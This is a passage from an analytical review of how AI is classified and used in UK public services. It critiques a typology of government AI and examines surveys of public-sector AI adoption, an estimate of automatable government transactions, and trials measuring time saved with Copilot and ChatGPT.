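Assessors with the right documents should usually agree on the class. A simple statistical model for ranking benefit claims would be glass-box, and a neural network would be black-box. But the class would not depend on how well the ranking worked or whether it was fair to single parents. A department could therefore use the five classes to describe the system it has bought, and Straub's dimensions, preferably without the three-point scores, as prompts for judging how that system works in practice.

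Another problem is that the dimensions overlap. Straub and colleagues attach the ISO/IEC document on bias to operational fitness, but unfair treatment is also a normative matter, so the extra checks on single parents could count against the system twice. In the companion paper, they concede that some concepts, such as accountability, may belong to more than one domain. The dimensions also depend on one another. Epistemic alignment is supposed to show whether claims about fitness are justified, yet the weapons in their example score "advanced" on fitness and only "nominal" on epistemic alignment, so by the framework's own logic the "advanced" rating needs better evidence.

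The typology also has no level for a system that doesn't work. Straub and colleagues assume that every system in use has at least basic fitness, because governments withdraw the failures. They cite a study in which about half of the decisions to pause or cancel automated systems related to doubts about effectiveness. That helps explain why governments drop systems, but it doesn't show how many poor ones stay in use. A typology for government AI should have a place for such systems. Rystrøm and colleagues describe one, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

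Scholars have cited the article more than they have used its framework. The University of Bath's page for Straub and colleagues shows 73 citations, and Morgan's profile there shows 60, but published attempts to score a real system on the three dimensions are hard to find, as are detailed criticisms of the dimensions. Straub and Bright (2025) offered the three concepts as examples of what a shared language might include in *Unite the study of AI in government*, a two-page comment in *AI & Society*. They wrote that the field still lacked an accepted typology and that a unified framework would need input from several disciplines.

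The imprecision they complained of has continued. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government from 2019 to 2025. For 55% of the papers, the researchers could not tell for certain which of the five classes the paper was about, and 41% drew at least one conclusion that went beyond the kind of system studied. A second author checked each judgement that counted against a paper and overturned 20 of 148, so the figures are probably low. The rates did not change significantly over the period.

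## Measuring the use of AI in public services

Rystrøm and colleagues often could not tell which kind of AI a paper on government was about. Morgan and her colleagues at the Turing's Public Policy Programme avoided this problem in two surveys, one of public service workers and one of doctors, by defining each kind of AI for respondents and asking about it separately. Morgan also co-wrote an estimate of how much government paperwork AI could automate.

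### Public service workers in 2023

*Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports survey answers from 938 people working in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. The survey took place in November 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

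The team asked about three types of AI. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text or images in response to a prompt. Decision-support AI gives predictions, recommendations or rankings to help people make decisions, such as which emergency patient to see first. Perceptive AI processes images or sound, for example to check passport photographs. Generative AI was the newest of the three but already the most common, used by 22% of respondents, compared with 10% for decision-support AI and 9% for perceptive AI. Use was highest in universities (36%) and schools (31%), and lower in the NHS (17%), the emergency services (12%) and social care (11%).

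Among respondents, 45% knew of generative AI in use in their area of work, about twice the 22% who said they used it themselves. The team asked only those who knew of it whether they used it. A nurse who used ChatGPT but knew of no colleagues who did, and who took the first question to be about colleagues, would have answered no and not been counted as a user, so the 22% may be slightly low for this sample.

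Bright and colleagues attribute the rapid spread to bottom-up adoption, in which workers start using a tool that their employer has neither bought nor introduced. A hospital has to specify, buy and install a triage system, whereas a teacher can open ChatGPT in a browser. Workers can fit such a tool to their own needs, which may be why they like it. But each worker has to judge the risks alone, and workers in the same service may treat the public differently.

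Of the 209 respondents who used generative AI, only 32% (about 67 people) said their workplace had clear guidance on it, while 61% trusted what it produced. The paper's abstract attributes the 32% to "respondents", but the team put both questions only to these users. The 61% is weak evidence of how much public servants in general trust generative AI, because people who distrust ChatGPT are less likely to use it.

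NHS staff thought that bureaucracy took up almost 50% of their week and that AI could bring this below 30%. Bright and colleagues suggest that a saving of this size, about one day in a five-day week, could support a four-day week. These figures are staff estimates rather than measured savings. Each person estimated how much of the week went on bureaucracy and administration, then said whether AI could reduce it and, if so, by how much. If the published average leaves out the people who answered no or were unsure, it overstates what NHS staff as a whole expected. Only 17% used generative AI, so most had little experience on which to base their estimates.

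Bright and colleagues warn that people who take paid online surveys are probably not typical of the public sector. The researchers also don't know what jobs their respondents did, so someone counted under schools could be an IT technician who never teaches.

### The follow-up in 2025

Several of the same researchers, without Morgan, ran a larger survey in March 2025, again through Prolific, of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the 999 UK respondents used generative AI and describes this as a rise from 22%.

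The two figures don't cover quite the same people. In 2025 respondents could say that they had used AI but had stopped, and the 55% appears to include those who had stopped. The generative AI figures for the four regions, weighted by sample size, average 68%, which is the share that Esnaashari and colleagues give for everyone who has ever used generative AI at work. Across all regions, 63% of respondents were using some form of AI and another 11% had stopped. If UK users of generative AI stopped at the same rate, about 47% of UK respondents were still using it.

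The mix of professions also differs. In 2023, 43% of the sample worked in schools or universities, where use was highest. In 2025, only 29% of the UK sample worked in education, and a quarter worked in fields that the first survey mostly left out, such as transport, finance and digital services. This difference has little effect on the comparison. Esnaashari and colleagues break down the use of any type of AI by profession, and reweighting their UK figures to roughly the 2023 mix raises the total only from 61% to about 63%, compared with 33% in 2023. Use very probably rose a great deal among the sort of people who answer Prolific surveys, but by less than the increase from 22% to 55% between the two surveys.

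The follow-up also tests the idea of bottom-up adoption by asking whether respondents' organisations had adopted AI. In the UK, 36% said yes. Even if all of them had used generative AI, another 19% of the sample had used it although, as far as they knew, their employer had not adopted AI. At least a third of the UK users therefore look like bottom-up adopters. The rest could have started using it on their own or through their employer. The gap is much wider in the EU, where 65% had used generative AI and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

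Only 8% of UK respondents said they had heard of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, published in January 2024. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that guidance exists but does not reach workers. That is plausible, since 65% of UK respondents were concerned about a lack of guidance, but the 8% is weak evidence for it. The framework is for central government, where only 21% of the UK sample worked. Also, 9% of American respondents said they knew of it, which suggests that some people tick a title because it sounds familiar. Esnaashari and colleagues think reported awareness is probably too high.

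The paper also, oddly, defines decision-support AI as supporting medical decisions and perceptive AI as improving the internal workings of a healthcare service, which closely matches the wording of the questionnaire for doctors. If teachers and police officers read these definitions, the figures for both types are hard to interpret. The figure for generative AI should be more reliable, because its definition mentions ChatGPT.

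About 80% of generative AI users across the four regions said it made them more productive. Nearly a third said it had also raised what others expected of them at work, although under 20% said so in the UK. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that employers may use up the time saved by demanding more work.

### Doctors

Esnaashari also led the survey of doctors, which has a better sampling design. The team drew a random sample of about 30,000 people from the UK's medical register, and 929 completed the questionnaire between December 2023 and January 2024. They weighted the answers by age, gender, registration status and where the doctor qualified.

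A response rate of about 3% removes much of the benefit of random selection. Weighting can correct for having too few older doctors, but not for doctors interested in AI being more willing to answer, a possibility the paper acknowledges. Still, 16% of the doctors had used generative AI in their practice in the previous 12 months, close to the 17% of NHS workers in the Prolific survey a few weeks earlier. The share who had used diagnostic decision support, such as software that helps to read brain scans, was also 16%. Overall, 29% had used some form of AI, with rates ranging from 48% in radiology to 11% in psychiatry.

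The more useful results come from comparing doctors by the type of system they used most:

| Statement | Agreed, among 126 who mostly used diagnostic decision support | Agreed, among 113 who mostly used generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| It has increased my productivity | 45% | 62% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 62% | 19% |
| I have had enough training on it | 56% | 15% |
| I know how to raise concerns about it | 44% | 20% |
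| I could explain its outputs to patients | 70% | 34% |

Bottom-up adoption would produce this pattern. A hospital that buys software for reading scans has a reason to train people on it, but a doctor who opens ChatGPT to draft a letter gets no training. The doctors rated themselves, and nobody checked whether their diagnoses improved or their work went faster. Only 30% of all respondents said they understood who is responsible when a decision involving AI is wrong. Morgan and colleagues discuss this problem of liability in their paper on clinical teams.

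### Counting government transactions

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Morgan and their co-authors studied government work directly, rather than asking workers about it, to find out how many dealings central government has with citizens and businesses each year and how many of these AI could partly take over.

They began with 377 services, such as passport applications, from a list that civil servants maintain online. They found recorded transaction volumes for 118 of these, mostly on a government platform that stopped publishing in 2017. For the other 259, they built a statistical model to estimate volumes from the type of service and visits to its web page. The total came to 965 million transactions a year, but a single service, for checking whether a vehicle is taxed, accounted for more than 600 million. They then set aside services that only give information, and some they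 could not assess. That left 201 services in which government has to make a decision, with 143 million transactions.

The paper plays down the model's errors because the model supplied only 99 million of the 965 million transactions. This is less reassuring for the 143 million figure, because without the vehicle check fewer than 365 million transactions remain, and the model supplied more than a quarter of them.

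To judge what AI could automate, Morgan and her co-authors read the web page of each service and worked out what officials would have to do. They assigned each service about seven tasks, chosen from 193 standard tasks in an international classification of occupations. Filing information and checking its accuracy were among the most common. Following a long-standing idea in labour economics, they counted a task as routine if it is repetitive and follows rules, and they scored each service by the share of its tasks that were routine. They called a service "highly automatable" if that share was at least 75%. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, and those 149 handle 84% of the 143 million transactions.

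The time saving follows in three steps:

- 84% of 143 million is about 120 million transactions.
- One minute saved on each is 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours.
- A full-time employee works 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,690 hours a year, so 2 million hours is roughly 1,200 years of work.

Saving a minute on each of the 143 million transactions would save about 1,400 years of work, not 1,200 as the abstract can seem to suggest. More importantly, the one-minute saving is an assumption. Saving ten seconds would give 200 years, and saving ten minutes would give 12,000. The civil service has about 500,000 employees, so 1,200 years of work is about a quarter of 1% of its annual capacity, which is modest for what the paper calls a "huge potential opportunity".

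The score itself can mislead because it gives every task the same weight. Suppose a benefit claim involves six routine tasks of one minute each and two half-hour interviews. Six of the eight tasks are routine, so the service counts as highly automatable, but those six tasks take up only six of its 66 minutes. The authors state this limitation. They also had no data on how much of the work was already automated, and officials can't save time on checks that a computer already does.

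Other errors make the estimate too low. The team counted only transactions that start a service, so it included about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. It also left out local government and the NHS. Newer AI can do much work that isn't routine. When the team looked again at 20 services with low scores, it judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one.

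The authors did most of this as desk research, without the departments that run the services, and they recommend that officials help with a more detailed count. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), consultants at the firm Baringa, argue in *Government may need to rethink its search area* that automating dealings with citizens delivers less than departments expect, and that savings are more likely in back-office work. The 2025 survey gives them some support, because working directly with the public was the least common use of generative AI in every profession. But their criticism only partly applies to the transactions study, since much of the work it counts, such as filing and checking, happens in the back office.

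### Trials of time saved

Trials can show whether any of this potential saves time in practice. The most widely quoted British figure is a saving of 26 minutes a day, from a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. That figure came from users' own reports, with no formal comparison group. A UK government press release equated it to nearly two weeks per person per year. Programmers who used AI coding assistants saved 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

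That criticism comes from another department, the Department for Work and Pensions. Its *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison is an improvement, but the result is fragile. Staff volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and nobody recorded how long tasks took before the trial. The estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes until the government economists who ran the analysis adjusted for interest in AI, which they asked about after people had already used Copilot. The 19 minutes is an average over eight tasks, from 9 minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. Together, the eight estimates come to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved over an hour.

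The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found much smaller time savings after adjusting staff's own estimates. Staff kept diaries of what they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. The evaluation then counted time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because Copilot was there. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents had the largest remaining saving, at 1.3 hours.

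The evaluators also observed six Copilot users and five non-users at work. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, against more than 41 for non-users, and their summaries were better. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel. Their emails were better, but they finished them only 13 seconds faster, a saving of about 3%. Computer Weekly reported a later Turing Institute estimate that generative AI could cut the half hour public sector workers spend on email each day by 70%. The groups observed were too small to establish how much time AI saves, but the results are a reason to time people at work before applying an estimate to the whole public sector.

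The study with the strongest design took place in schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* describes a randomised trial with 259 science teachers at 68 English secondary schools, 34 of which were assigned to use ChatGPT with a guide on how to use it well. Teachers at those schools spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for Years 7 and 8, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others, a saving of 31%. *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, a summary from the National Foundation for Educational Research, which ran the evaluation, reports no evidence of a difference in the quality of the resources. Because schools were assigned at random, teachers' enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to explain the saving. However, the saving is 25 minutes a week, not a day, and covers one part of a teacher's job. The teachers used ChatGPT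 3.5, which is now very old, so a current model might save more.

Time saved by using AI doesn't necessarily save taxpayers money. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 89% of users who saved time spent it on other work. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that Copilot raised productivity, although it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* cites research by American and Danish academics who found that chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time, or about 13 minutes per working day, without necessarily raising earnings or productivity.

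In June 2026, NHS England gave 505,000 staff access to Copilot, after a trial in which 30,000 people saved an estimated 43 minutes a day each (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). That is about three and a half hours over a five-day week, roughly half the saving NHS workers expected in 2023.
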